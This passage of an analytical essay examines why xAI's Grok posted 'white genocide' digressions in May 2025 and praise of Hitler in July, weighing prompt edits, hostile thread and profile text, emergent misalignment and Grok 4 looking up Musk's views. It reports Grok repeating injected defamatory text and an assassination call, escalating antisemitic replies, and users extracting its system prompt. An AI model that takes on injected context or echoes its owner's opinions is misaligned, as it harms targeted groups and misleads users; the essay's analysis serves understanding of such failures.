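The old instruction to reflect a post's tone, which xAI blamed for the July outburst, is fairly similar to the one in this experiment. Walls noticed that, two days before the outburst, xAI had also removed lines from Grok's prompt that advised caution about X posts and web results. This change may have mattered too. Liu and colleagues tried the opposite, adding a system message that marked the inserted text as untrusted evidence. With the message, none of the 105 answers in any of the four tests was misaligned, compared with between 40% and 56% without it.

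They also tested Grok 4.1, which came out months after July 2025. When the bad advice appeared as Grok's own earlier answers and the user asked it to continue in that style, 35% of its answers were misaligned after the financial advice and 19% after the sports advice. When the same text appeared as the output of a tool, such as a search, the rate was below 2%. If the older Grok worked the same way, its own posts in a thread were a greater danger than anything it found through search. But that depends on whether xAI's software gave the model those posts as its own turns or as quoted text, and outsiders don't know which.

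The experiment has other limits as evidence about July. The effect depends on the model, since GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not show it. The harmful text was bad advice, not racial hatred. When the researchers retrieved the documents by search, the harm stayed largely on topic. An instruction to continue raised unsafe answers about sports from 2.6% to 54.5%, while the effect on unrelated questions was small and not statistically significant. A bot that found antisemitic posts through search might therefore become antisemitic about a surname and still give sensible answers about the weather service, which is roughly what Grok did.

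Grok can also copy a style simply because a user asks it to. In an exchange that Migliarini and colleagues collected, a user asked Grok to translate a message of condolence about deadly rains in Nepal into the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words, and it did. Grok did what the user asked, so this exchange is not an example of the model going beyond a request.

An in-between case came on Tuesday 11 August 2026, when Grok posted the baseless claim that Musk watched child sexual abuse material, as well as a call to assassinate him. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026), users had apparently put this text in their profiles and then manipulated the bot into repeating it. The posts show that a few strangers could control what the account said by using text from outside the thread. It is implausible that Musk ordered the posts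 or that the company trained Grok to write them.

Profile text may already have been part of Grok's input in July 2025. When Grok tagged Pliny the Liberator in a stranger's thread that week, Pliny asked why, and Grok cited the wording of his profile. The August posts make that explanation more believable than most of those Grok gave for its own behaviour. They are still a weak parallel to the praise of Hitler, because repeating a slogan on request is easier than improvising in the same spirit for hours.

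X already had plenty of antisemitic posts that Grok could read in June 2025, yet that month Grok was still calling claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic. Hostile context explains well why the July replies escalated and varied so much from thread to thread, but not why Grok had become so much more susceptible to it. Explaining that still requires a change in Grok's instructions, search system or weights.

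### Musk as Grok's idea of itself

The best evidence that a Grok model developed a political tendency nobody had written into its prompt comes from the days just after the outburst and concerns Grok 4, which Musk launched on 9 July.

Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked Grok 4 to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and users can read a version of them. While Howard waited, he saw the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views". Gizmodo reports that Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel".

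In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports paying $22.50 for an account and getting the same behaviour on his first attempt. The reasoning began with the statement that Grok had no personal opinions but was built to seek truth. Grok then searched the web for Musk's stance, and searched X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The stated reason was that Musk's view "could provide context, given his influence". The searches returned ten web pages and 19 posts, and Grok again answered "Israel".

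Other users found that Grok also searched for Musk's views on other subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists abortion, the First Amendment and immigration, and adds that a question about the best type of mango did not prompt such a search. Grok did not search for Musk's views every time, even with the question about Israel. For one user, it looked for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

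Willison did not think xAI had told Grok to consult Musk's views, though that was the obvious suspicion and Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) called his finding "the real smoking gun". When he asked Grok for its system prompt, the text he got did not mention Musk, and neither did the instructions for the search tool. The prompt told Grok to reveal its instructions only if a user explicitly asked for them, which suggests that xAI was not trying to keep them secret. For controversial questions, it told Grok to look for sources that represented "all parties/stakeholders".

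Willison guessed that the model "knows" that it is Grok, that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so when someone asks for its opinion, it looks up what Musk thinks. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line of the model's reasoning that fits this well: "As Grok, built by xAI, alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". Read suggests that the word "stakeholders" in the prompt contributed, because the model's reasoning seemed to treat Musk as an important stakeholder.

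A change of wording supports Willison's guess. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches and, despite the demand for a single word, gave a long answer with a table of arguments for each side. An instruction to consult Musk on controversial subjects should have applied to both questions, which concerned the same controversy, but only the "you" version asked for Grok's own opinion. The test does not rule out training, though. If xAI had rewarded Grok for agreeing with its owner, the habit could also have appeared mainly in response to questions about Grok's views.

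xAI's response points to the model as well. By 13 July, The Decoder reports, the company had added a comment to the prompt. It stated that taking preferences from the developers' public remarks was not the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI, and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". On 15 July, it explained in a post on X that when users asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion. Knowing that xAI had made it, it then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to "align itself with the company". This explanation suited xAI, because it cleared everyone of having ordered the searches. But it agrees with what Willison had found four days earlier, and the company was admitting that its model had a political habit that a line in the prompt could only cover up.

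In the same post, xAI wrote that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found "a viral meme where it called itself 'MechaHitler'". This cannot be how the name began, because the meme consisted of Grok's posts from 8 July. But it is an example of contagion on a larger scale. An earlier model's posts became news, and Grok 4 found the coverage and treated the name as its own, even though X had deleted many of the original posts.

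xAI changed the prompts for both problems. Willison (2025) quotes the new lines. Grok's answers now had to come from its "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. On questions about its own identity, it was to distrust anything that outsiders had written, "even if search results are about Grok". The company soon added "even when asked" to the advice against searching for such things.

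Read used these findings to explain the outburst. He argues that Grok may have become MechaHitler because it was "trying very hard to be like Elon Musk", the same reason it looked up Musk's view of Israel. Musk had encouraged the comparison since he launched Grok, when he described it as "based" and fond of sarcasm and joked that he had no idea who could have guided it that way. Much of what people wrote about Grok treated it as a copy of Musk's personality, and some of that writing was probably in its training text.

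The next step in the argument depends on Read's view that Musk is a well-documented antisemite. Musk has denied being antisemitic. Read thinks Musk has the sense to stop short of praising Hitler, but that a chatbot that matches patterns and generates answers likely to win approval would have no basis for stopping there and would extend the pattern further. He calls this speculation and offers it as a factor in addition to a badly worded prompt and altered training data.

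One piece of evidence for imitation dates from before Grok 4's launch. During the same run of strange answers, Grok wrote a reply about Jeffrey Epstein as if it were Musk. Walls thought that a strong identification with Musk united Grok's odd behaviour that week, and suspected that Grok 4 was already running. Imitation would also explain why Grok's politics moved towards Musk's over the holiday weekend before the replies became monstrous, which the other two mechanisms leave unexplained.

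Still, the argument leaves a gap between imitating Musk and posting about Hitler. When people could read Grok's reasoning, it imitated Musk by looking up his posts, and on the question closest to the subject of the July posts, this led it to side with Israel. For 8 July, only the finished replies are available, and they show no sign that the bot had consulted Musk's posts. The imitation was also inconsistent. On 10 July, Grok 4 gave an answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation that Musk called idiotic. The neo-Nazi accounts goading the bot were a much more direct model for what it wrote, and it could have copied them without drawing on Musk's views.

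### Why drift fits May badly

The South Africa replies don't fit the pattern of emergent misalignment, which makes a model behave badly in many different ways, in some of its answers. In May Grok kept returning to one subject, made nearly the same few points each time, and often hedged them. Nothing in the experiments suggests that bad training in general would make a model respond to a dog photo by discussing farm attacks in South Africa. Strengthening one internal feature can cause a fixation like that, as it did in Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge model, but somebody has to choose the feature. thezvi made the same distinction in July, when he called the May episode "one particular absurd quirk".

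The context of the threads doesn't explain the posts any better. Most threads contained nothing hostile for Grok to copy. Once Grok had mentioned white genocide in a thread, that mention could have led it to return to the subject there, but this doesn't explain why it raised the subject in so many unconnected threads on the same day.

Imitation of Musk is a weak explanation, even though he was posting about South Africa that week. The searches that Willison documented came from a later model, and direct requests for an opinion triggered them. A question about how often a streaming service has changed its name is not such a request. Grok also contradicted Musk about white genocide on the day of the outburst, which it would not have done if it had been faithfully imitating him.

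Only one output from that week, the 15 May reply questioning the Holocaust death toll, resembles emergent misalignment, because Sturgeon and colleagues found the largest shift in doubts about atrocities. But Grok's approved prompt is a simpler explanation for that reply.

So drift can explain only a small part of what happened in May. Whoever made the edit may have meant it to affect only answers about South Africa. If the instruction did not make that clear, the model could have applied it to questions about puppies and baseball as well. Grok would then have gone beyond what the person wanted, but the edit would still have supplied the subject and prompted Grok to raise it.

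## Was the cause in the instructions or in the model?

An operator can delete a bad instruction within minutes, but a tendency in the model's weights stays until someone retrains or replaces the model. In the meantime, another instruction or a hostile thread can bring it out. xAI's repairs after both episodes mostly changed prompts and the code that assembles them. Those repairs were enough if the instructions were the whole cause, but they would have left any tendency in the weights in place.

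### May: a line in the prompt or a second model

Matthew Guzdial told 404 Media that he suspected the prompt in May because a change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge model, to which Mark Riedl compared Grok, is an exception to the first reason, because a change inside that model did produce irrelevant answers. Riedl also considered whether fine-tuning had gone wrong through over-fitting, in which a model applies a newly learned pattern far too widely and performs worse. But Grok seems to have worked much as usual apart from the digressions. It counted HBO Max's name changes correctly and explained white genocide in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a *Star Wars* character.

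Colin Fraser, the Meta data scientist who doubted that Grok had recited its real prompt, also thought the cause was a piece of text, but one outside Grok's system prompt. He suspected that a second AI model, hidden from users and able to search the web and X, wrote a "Post Analysis" that xAI's software inserted into Grok's context. In his theory, someone had given the bad instruction to this second model, which began "over-eagerly referring to White Genocide", and Grok picked up the subject from the Post Analysis. Landymore reports that Fraser pointed to several replies in which Grok had mentioned a Post Analysis.

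Users who asked Grok for its prompt should have seen different results under the two versions. If the line was in Grok's system prompt, Grok could copy it, and different users should have received the same sentence with the prompt's ordinary lines around it. If Fraser was right, the system prompt would have contained nothing about South Africa. Grok might still have quoted the analysis, but the wording would probably have varied from thread to thread, and it would have read more like commentary than an order.

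The answers that users got from Grok don't settle the question. Zeynep Tufekci received an order that Grok presented as part of its system prompt. If the text was genuine, it favours the simpler version, but Fraser thought Grok had put it together from the evidence available to it. The label "Post Analysis" favours Fraser's version because it is an odd phrase for Grok to invent in several conversations. Grok could have picked up the idea of a secret instruction from X, where many people were already talking about one. But it could also have found the label through search once somebody had posted it.

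When a baseball podcast asked for the statistics of Orioles player Gunnar Henderson, Grok gave a figure and continued, "Regarding the South African context". The question had no South African context, so something else in Grok's input had probably supplied one. An analysis of the post would explain the phrase slightly better than an instruction would, but a single phrase is weak evidence.

xAI's May statement mentions the bot's prompt and no second model, which counts against Fraser. The line that Willison could not find in the published prompts makes Fraser's theory more plausible, because it shows that by July at the latest Grok could receive instructions that the public had not seen. Nobody outside the company knows whether a second model ever wrote any of them.

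In either version, nobody had to change Grok's weights, and xAI could fix the problem by deleting text. Grok's quick recovery is consistent with that. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*, Grok appeared to work normally the next day and refused to discuss this and other conspiracy theories. Fortune's reporters did get an answer about white genocide that day. The refusals may mean that xAI added a precaution as well as removing the edit.

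### Softer answers under an unchanged prompt

Grok's answers about Musk earlier in the year are better evidence of changes that a published prompt doesn't reveal. They were still softer in the April tests, long after xAI had removed the February instruction that shielded him, and xAI said the prompt had not changed since. The Decoder reports that Grok also became more cautious about climate change and Trump's approach to democracy.

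The Decoder suggested that xAI might have fine-tuned the model or used "output probability calibration", which would mean adjusting the probabilities the model computes for certain words before the software picks one. Hidden text of the kind Fraser described could have had a similar effect. Because the caution extended to climate change, it seems more likely that xAI trained the model to answer carefully in general than that it added a rule to protect Musk. Chance and different search results may also explain some of the caution.

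### July: the app and the reply bot

The best argument that the instructions caused the July posts is that the private Grok app stayed normal. If the app and the reply bot had the same weights on 8 July, the difference in their behavior must have come from the context or from what the software did with the finished text. thezvi reported on 9 July that only the public Grok had gone wrong, and concluded that "context and configurations matter".

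But thezvi was relying on an absence of bad reports "for now", and nobody seems to have tested the app that day with the worst threads. Private chats with Grok rarely involve groups of neo-Nazis, so if Grok had a tendency that only a hostile thread could bring out, the app might have had it too without anyone noticing. The comparison also assumes that the app and the bot ran the same model, which xAI never confirmed.

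The fact that the posts stopped is weaker evidence, because xAI removed the old code, rebuilt the bot's software and switched to Grok 4 in the same few days. Nobody outside the company saw how the original bot behaved without that code.

### Musk blames the foundation model

On 12 July, the date on xAI's statement, Musk gave a different explanation. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) embeds his posts next to the company's. He wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both a caricature of a left-winger and "mechahitler". He said he had spent several hours trying to fix this through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the large general model that a company trains before adapting it to a product. Musk expected xAI's next foundation model, V7, to be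 much better. The following day he complained that the internet held a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense, a much smaller one of right-wing nonsense and not much in between.

This is hard to reconcile with xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Musk referred to MechaHitler by name, which makes it less likely that he was only explaining why Grok's politics were hard to adjust in general, while xAI was explaining what set off the posts on 8 July. If a few leftover instructions had been the whole problem, deleting them would have solved it, and Musk would not have needed to spend hours rewriting the prompt.

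Musk has also agreed with his company. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reports that he blamed "a system prompt regression" (a regression is a software change that makes something worse or brings back an old fault). He isn't a neutral witness either, because if the fault lies with the text of the internet, neither he nor his staff is to blame, and the next model sounds like the fix. His remark is still useful evidence because he was describing an attempt he had made himself. If his description is accurate, changing the prompt could move Grok from one extreme to the other, and the model made it hard to get anything in between.

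### Whether a prompt could have been enough

thezvi did not believe that a prompt alone could have caused the outburst. He was "very confident" that the published line about "politically incorrect" claims would have done nothing of the sort to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. His default explanation was fine-tuning, with other changes helping it along. He wrote this three days before xAI listed the reactivated instructions, however, so he was judging a single line, and not one that xAI later blamed. His comparison also leaves room for both causes. If a sentence is harmless in Claude and dangerous in Grok, the models must differ in some important way, but the sentence may still be what sets Grok off.

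roon, a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that xAI "must have beat this guy up pretty hard". He was referring to how difficult it is to make a model even centrist after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the better-rated kind more likely. He also thought prompts had trouble overriding a model's writing style, worldview and "taboos".

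But when the journalist Joe Weisenthal asked why an invisible prompt wouldn't be enough, roon conceded that it could work, but said it would turn the model into a "clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". He supposed this was what Grok was doing. In the same week, Grok praised Hitler under Andrew Torba's post, opposed genocidal "solutions" when a Jewish user asked, and blamed Trump for gutting the National Weather Service. This inconsistency looks more like the badly prompted model roon described than one xAI had successfully trained into a new ideology.

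Read reports a common objection to the prompt theory, which is that editing a prompt isn't generally enough to change a chatbot's whole personality. He also notes that retraining is expensive, and he thinks prompt edits and retraining probably both contributed. The New York Times tests showed that different prompts could change Grok's answers to survey questions, but giving a conservative answer about government is a much smaller change than recommending Hitler.

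In *Elon Boasts of Grok's Incredible Cognitive Power*, Tangermann relays a more specific account from a person who had worked closely with Grok models and spoke to The Information, a technology news site. This person said the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but the new version on X appeared to lack some basic controls that developers usually add after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The source no longer worked with the models and was probably judging from the outside. Still, missing controls would help explain why such mild instructions had such extreme effects.

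Andreas Schou, an AI researcher whom Cooper (2025) interviewed for *The American Prospect*, thinks a model does most of the computation for an answer before its later training blocks that answer. Cooper compares this later training to a series of gates. Large models' training data typically includes *Mein Kampf* and 4chan, so the material for an antisemitic reply is already in their weights. An instruction not to worry about giving offence could then hold open a gate that would otherwise block such a reply.

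Cooper goes further and argues that training a model to be "anti-woke" activates every antisocial association in the English language, including Nazism. That is too strong as an explanation of Grok, because xAI moved many of Grok's answers to the right that summer, but Grok praised Hitler only during one short period. However, those shifts came mostly from prompts, and retraining could have broader effects.

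### Was Grok 4 already running?

Wyatt Walls, who suspected fine-tuning, also suggested that the July bot was already Grok 4. According to Read, Walls argued that xAI had quietly put the new model on X before its official launch on 9 July. He pointed to the bot's reply about Jeffrey Epstein, in which it identified with Musk, much as Grok 4 did later when it looked up Musk's opinions.

If Walls was right, the app and the bot may have had different weights, and the app's normal behaviour would no longer be evidence against a fault in the model. A new model could also explain why the answers changed over the holiday weekend. The reply about Jewish executives, which Axios dates to 5 July, came before both xAI's code update and the published line about "politically incorrect" claims, so neither can have caused it unless xAI had changed the live prompt before the public copy.

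CBS News attributes the antisemitic posts to Grok 3, and The Decoder writes that xAI then removed Grok 3's permission to be "politically incorrect". Both may have relied on the official launch date. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* quotes a reply from the episode in which the bot wrote that "Grok 4 hasn't launched yet". This is very weak evidence of which model was running, because the launch date was public and a model can't reliably report its own version unless its training or context contains it. The resemblance to Musk is also inconclusive, since Grok 3 could have learned from much of the same writing about Grok and its owner. Walls's suggestion is plausible, but nothing public confirms it.

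Grok's answers could also have changed because its search system began to return more partisan material, even if its prompt and weights stayed the same. The published prompt would not have shown this change. An X user whom thezvi quotes blamed the first partisan answers on the "RAG pipeline" (retrieval-augmented generation), the software that retrieves sources and adds them to the context. Those answers relied on a few sources, chiefly the Heritage Foundation. thezvi could not tell whether someone had steered the choice of sources or Grok had simply used whatever it found.

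### The natural experiment with the "politically incorrect" line

In July xAI added the line about "politically incorrect" claims to Grok's published prompt, removed it about two days later and apparently restored it a week after that, which came close to a public test of the line's effect. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* dates the addition to 7:01 PM Eastern on Sunday 6 July, and *Grok halts text posts after going off rails* (2025) reports that xAI removed the line after Tuesday's posts.

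Reports disagree about whether xAI's 15 July update allowed such answers. The Decoder's summary of the New York Times study says that xAI went back to a prompt that allowed them, and MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* also found the line allowing them in the published instructions. But BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that the update seemed to have removed that line. The reports may describe different files, because xAI kept separate prompts for the bot and the chat assistant, and Willison lists separate changes to two files that day. The Times was recreating the public bot, so its account is probably the right one for the replies on X.

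| Period in 2025 | "Politically incorrect" line | Old instructions | Official model | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evening of 6 July | Not in the published prompt | Inactive | Grok 3 | Partisan answers and the reply about Jewish executives |
| Evening of 6 July to late 7 July | Present | Inactive | Grok 3 | Partisan answers, but no known praise of Hitler |
| Late 7 July to the afternoon of 8 July | Present until xAI reacted to the posts | Active | Grok 3 | Praise of Hitler and "MechaHitler" |
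| 9 to 14 July | Removed from the bot's prompt, but in Grok 4's by 11 July | Deleted | Grok 4 from 9 July | No second outburst |
| From 15 July | Probably restored for the bot | Deleted | Grok 4 | Apparently no second outburst |

Apparently nothing on the same scale followed when the line was restored. This suggests that the line alone wasn't enough to make Grok praise Hitler, which is consistent with xAI's conclusion from its ablations that other lines were responsible.

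The comparison is poor, though, because xAI had changed so much else. Grok had a new model and rebuilt software. A filter now checked its replies, so it could have produced antisemitic text that the public never saw. In the prompt changes of 15 July, xAI also instructed it to rely on "independent analysis", to distrust what outsiders wrote about its identity and, according to BusinessGhana, to find sources representing all parties. Any of these changes might have kept the restored line harmless, so the calm after 15 July doesn't show that the line was harmless a week earlier, when the old instructions were also active.

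The period just before the outburst allows a cleaner comparison, because for about 31 hours, from Sunday evening to 11 PM Pacific on Monday, the published line was in force without the old instructions. xAI has mentioned no change of model between then and Tuesday, and no recorded praise of Hitler seems to come from those hours. That supports xAI's account, because the old instructions became active shortly before the replies got much worse. But Grok was probably also seeing more hostile material on Tuesday than on Monday, from the Steinberg posts and the far-right accounts goading it.

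The prompt that xAI published in May already contained a line very similar to the reactivated one about not deferring to mainstream authority. In June, apparently with that line still in place, Grok called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic. So that line wasn't enough to make Grok antisemitic either, at least with the model and search system it had in June.

### An instruction that sets off a disposition

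The evidence for the instructions and the evidence for the model conflict less than they seem to. Let r(I, M) be the share of antisemitic replies that a bot with instructions I and model M gives in a fixed set of threads. The following percentages are invented:

| | Well-guarded model | Loosely guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Old instructions | 0.1% | 10% |

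If a company removed the old instructions from the loosely guarded model, the rate would fall from 10% to 0.1%, and the company could honestly report that the instructions were the cause. A critic who put the same instructions into the well-guarded model would see a rate of 0.1% and could just as honestly conclude that no prompt does this by itself. Dividing the blame into percentages makes no sense in a case like this, because nearly all of the harm depends on combining the old instructions with the loosely guarded model.

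The July record fits such a combination fairly well. By 5 July Grok was already going along with users on an antisemitic claim about Hollywood, so it was susceptible before the old instructions became active. This may have come from new training, a different model or a change in its search system, but the public evidence doesn't show which. The old instructions then probably pushed Grok much further, with help from the users who were goading it.

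In May the model's part was much smaller than in July. The edit supplied the subject, and Grok mainly just followed it, even where it made no sense. Many chatbots might have done the same with a badly worded instruction, and deleting the text probably fixed the South Africa posts completely. In July, deleting the old instructions would have removed the trigger, but not necessarily what had made Grok susceptible to it. Grok 4 may have lacked that weakness, or xAI's new filter and prompts may have hidden it.

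## Who approved the changes, and did they want the result?

A complete technical account of the two episodes would not show who at xAI was responsible. That depends on two separate questions, whether someone in authority approved the change and whether the person behind it wanted the replies that followed. Proof that Musk ordered the May edit would not show that he wanted Grok to lecture about farm attacks under a photo of a puppy. xAI's horror at "MechaHitler" also doesn't rule out that someone had asked for a more offensive Grok.

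Earlier cases differ in whether the change was approved and whether its result was intended. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* recounts that in 2023 a Super Bowl post by President Joe Biden got 29 million impressions while Musk's got nine million. Musk flew back to Twitter's headquarters and demanded changes to the algorithm, and soon users were seeing a flood of his posts, which was more or less what he wanted. Google approved the push for variety that led Gemini to draw Asian Nazis, but it did not want those pictures. DiResta notes that the executive in charge paused the feature, explained what had happened and apologised. In February 2025, by xAI's account, an employee told Grok, without asking anyone, to ignore certain sources, and Grok apparently did as the employee intended.

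In the table below, "approved" means someone with authority over Grok asked for the change or agreed to it. "Wanted" means the person behind the change would have been content with what Grok posted.

| Approved? | Wanted? | Kind of failure | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None, from the company's point of view | Owner instruction: Musk or a deputy ordered replies about white genocide under any post | Owner instruction: Musk wanted a bot that praised Hitler |
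| Yes | No | Skill | Owner instruction: Musk or a deputy wanted Grok to take a side on South Africa, and the subject spilled into everything | Emergent drift: xAI set out to make Grok "politically incorrect", and the model went much further |
| No | Yes | Supervision | Rogue edit: an employee wanted the subject everywhere, as propaganda or to embarrass Musk | Someone restored the old lines on purpose, hoping for such posts (no public evidence points to this) |
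| No | No | Both | Rogue edit: an employee wanted a modest change and botched it | Reactivated instructions: a code update brought back lines that nobody had meant to bring back |

An approved change with an unwanted result is both steering and a loss of control, because someone in charge pushed the chatbot in a chosen direction and then could not control where it went. If a critic calls such an episode steering and an engineer calls it an accident, they may be describing the same events.

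xAI's own account of July is hard to place neatly. Whoever updated the code presumably had permission to work on it, and someone at xAI must once have approved the old instructions. What nobody approved, if the company is right, was their return. That makes it mainly a failure of supervision and skill together, though a reviewer who had read the update and missed the problem would shift more of the blame to skill. xAI has not said whether there was one.

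### What "unauthorized" leaves open

In its May statement, xAI wrote that "an unauthorized modification was made" without mentioning who made it. The word "unauthorized" describes the modification, not a person.

An "unauthorized" modification can be one made by an intruder. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* seems to use roughly this meaning when it notes that xAI had not explained how an unauthorized person got such access. The word can also mean that someone with legitimate access skipped a required step. xAI's text best supports this meaning, since the company went on to write that the change had circumvented code review. Most readers probably took the word to mean that nobody senior had agreed to the edit, but xAI did not write that.

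Read strictly, xAI's statement that the edit was unauthorized does not rule out Musk's involvement. If he had messaged an engineer that night asking for a line about South Africa in the prompt at once, and the engineer had added it without waiting for a reviewer, the edit would have broken the company's rules on prompt changes. xAI could then have called it unauthorized without saying anything strictly false. Whether a request from the owner counts as authorization depends on those rules, which xAI has not published.

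Gizmodo goes further and guesses that the insider was Musk, xAI's owner, because xAI strongly suggested an insider but avoided the language one would expect if that person were an employee. The wording doesn't make Musk more likely. Companies often avoid describing staff whom they may be disciplining, and xAI did mention employees when it promised to stop them changing the prompt without review. It would also be strange, though not impossible, for a company to accuse its own founder of violating its "core values". xAI did leave the possibility open, though a cofounder had ruled Musk out in one sentence in February and the company could have done so again.

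News reports supplied details that xAI had left out. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that xAI said an employee made the update. The claim that this employee had acted "without permission" would matter most for the question of approval. It comes from Grok's "rogue employee" reply, which NDTV's *A Rogue Employee Tweaked My Prompts* quotes.

The time of the edit is also weak evidence of who was behind it. Users joked about how late Musk stays up, but Gizmodo points out that he was travelling in the Middle East with Trump. At 3:15 AM in California it was 1:15 PM in Qatar, and an account that tracks his jet showed it landing in Doha at around that time. (If xAI really meant standard time, it was an hour later in Qatar.) Musk was therefore probably awake, so the hour is no reason to rule him out. A message from him in Doha could explain why someone edited the prompt in the middle of the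 night in California, but the editor could also have been an engineer who likes to work at night. Gizmodo concedes that it has no proof, and that workers who had seen Grok fact-check Musk may have wanted to tilt it in his favour.

Platformer also suspected Musk's lieutenants, which makes it harder to say whether the edit was approved. A deputy who believed he knew what Musk wanted may have felt no need to ask permission. The edit would then have been formally unauthorized, though the deputy might have considered it authorized, and Musk might have agreed if asked.

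According to an unconfirmed story, an xAI employee briefly merged an outsider's "white genocide" edit into the public prompt repository later that month. Without a reliable account, the story is not evidence about xAI's review process. Even if the story is true, it would not show who could change the live prompt, because the repository held a public copy that staff updated by hand.

### What staff have said since

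No current or former employee seems to have said publicly who wrote the May edit, or who first wrote the instructions that came back in July. The fullest testimony about how xAI worked in that period comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. He sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, claiming he was fired for raising safety concerns. He is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

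According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that Musk expected xAI to carry out appropriate safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the cofounder Jimmy Ba, flouted those directives. Kim claims that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety.

In the complaint, Kim's lawyers also present the July "MechaHitler" posts as proof that his warnings had been right, according to a passage quoted in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The lawyers add that he then worked on re-evaluating Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies.

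Kim repeated his criticism before the New York City Council on 16 October 2026. Kang (2026) reports in *xAI Safety* that he testified that he had directly built systems used to train and develop Grok, and that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. He also testified that his boss had called AI safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. When asked about Kim's dismissal, a SpaceX manager at the hearing said she did not know about it.

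These claims come from a man who is suing the company. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) noted that no court had tested them and that xAI and SpaceX had not immediately responded. The reported parts of his claims don't cover who could edit the prompt.

If Kim is right, a cofounder could ignore what Musk wanted on safety testing. That weakens an inference critics of xAI often make, that if xAI did something, Musk wanted it.

 

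This evidence makes the July posts look more like the result of neglect than of a plan. If xAI had wanted Grok to post what it did on 8 July, it would have had little reason to put an engineer to work on Grok's bias afterwards. Musk may still have pushed Grok's politics, because an owner can ask for safety tests and for a "politically incorrect" chatbot in the same week.

### Medlock and Yudkowsky on July

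While the posts were still news, people were already arguing about whether they were intentional. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that if someone had predicted in 2005 that an AI company would "accidentally" produce MechaHitler, he would have thought the prediction too pessimistic. James Medlock replied that it looked to him like "a case of succeeding at alignment, given Elon's posts". Alignment means making an AI system behave as its makers intend. On this view, the result was embarrassing only because it reflected Musk's opinions so bluntly.

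Yudkowsky called this "over-cynical". He thought the posts served neither Musk's interests nor his intentions, because they made the fight against "woke" AI look bad and alienated powerful people. He also pointed out that X had pulled Grok's ability to post. thezvi strongly agreed with him. He suspected that Musk's actual intentions were "rather vile", but thought Musk would have prevented the posts if he had known they were coming.

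Medlock's evidence is about Musk's opinions, while Yudkowsky's reply is about what Musk wanted his product to do. A chatbot could copy its owner's opinions perfectly and still post things he would never want posted under his company's name. So even if Medlock were right about the resemblance, that wouldn't show that anyone got what they intended.

The shutdown supports Yudkowsky's view, though less strongly than he suggested. He wrote that X acted "immediately", but Grok kept posting for hours after staff noticed the problem. The delay may mean that someone was content with the posts. Poor supervision is more likely, because in May xAI had promised a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

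A shutdown also shows only what a company wants after the public has reacted. Someone who enjoyed the posts might still have stopped them when the complaints arrived. But anyone could have foreseen those complaints, so if Musk wanted the posts, he would have had to want them for less than a day, just before Grok 4's launch.

The apology is weaker evidence that the result was unwanted, since apologising is easy and companies also do it for things they meant to do. The episode harmed Musk's interests, but only to a limited extent. Afterwards, a deal to give staff at the General Services Administration, a US government agency, access to Grok fell through, but in the same month xAI announced a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million.

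xAI's later actions fit the view, roughly thezvi's, that it approved the direction of the changes but did not want the result. It deleted Grok's praise of Hitler, but about a week later it apparently restored the line that allowed "politically incorrect" claims, which reveals more about its intentions than the deletion does. It also treated Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions as a fault, and Willison (2025) quotes the new instruction against it. Embarrassment may have forced that change, but xAI would not have written the instruction if it had considered a copy of Musk a success.

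xAI can still be to blame for a result it did not want. thezvi thought xAI should have tested even an innocuous-looking change before releasing it. An owner who asks for a chatbot that is willing to offend, and whose staff release it without adequate tests, accepts some risk of an outburst, even if he would have stopped this one.

### Whether anyone wanted the May replies

Grok's replies were a poor way to persuade people about South Africa, because propaganda works best when readers don't notice it and Grok's digressions were obvious. DiResta describes one reply in which Grok turned down a user's lewd advance by saying they were "talking serious stuff like South Africa". Within hours, people were laughing at the bot and news reports were explaining that the claim of white genocide was false.

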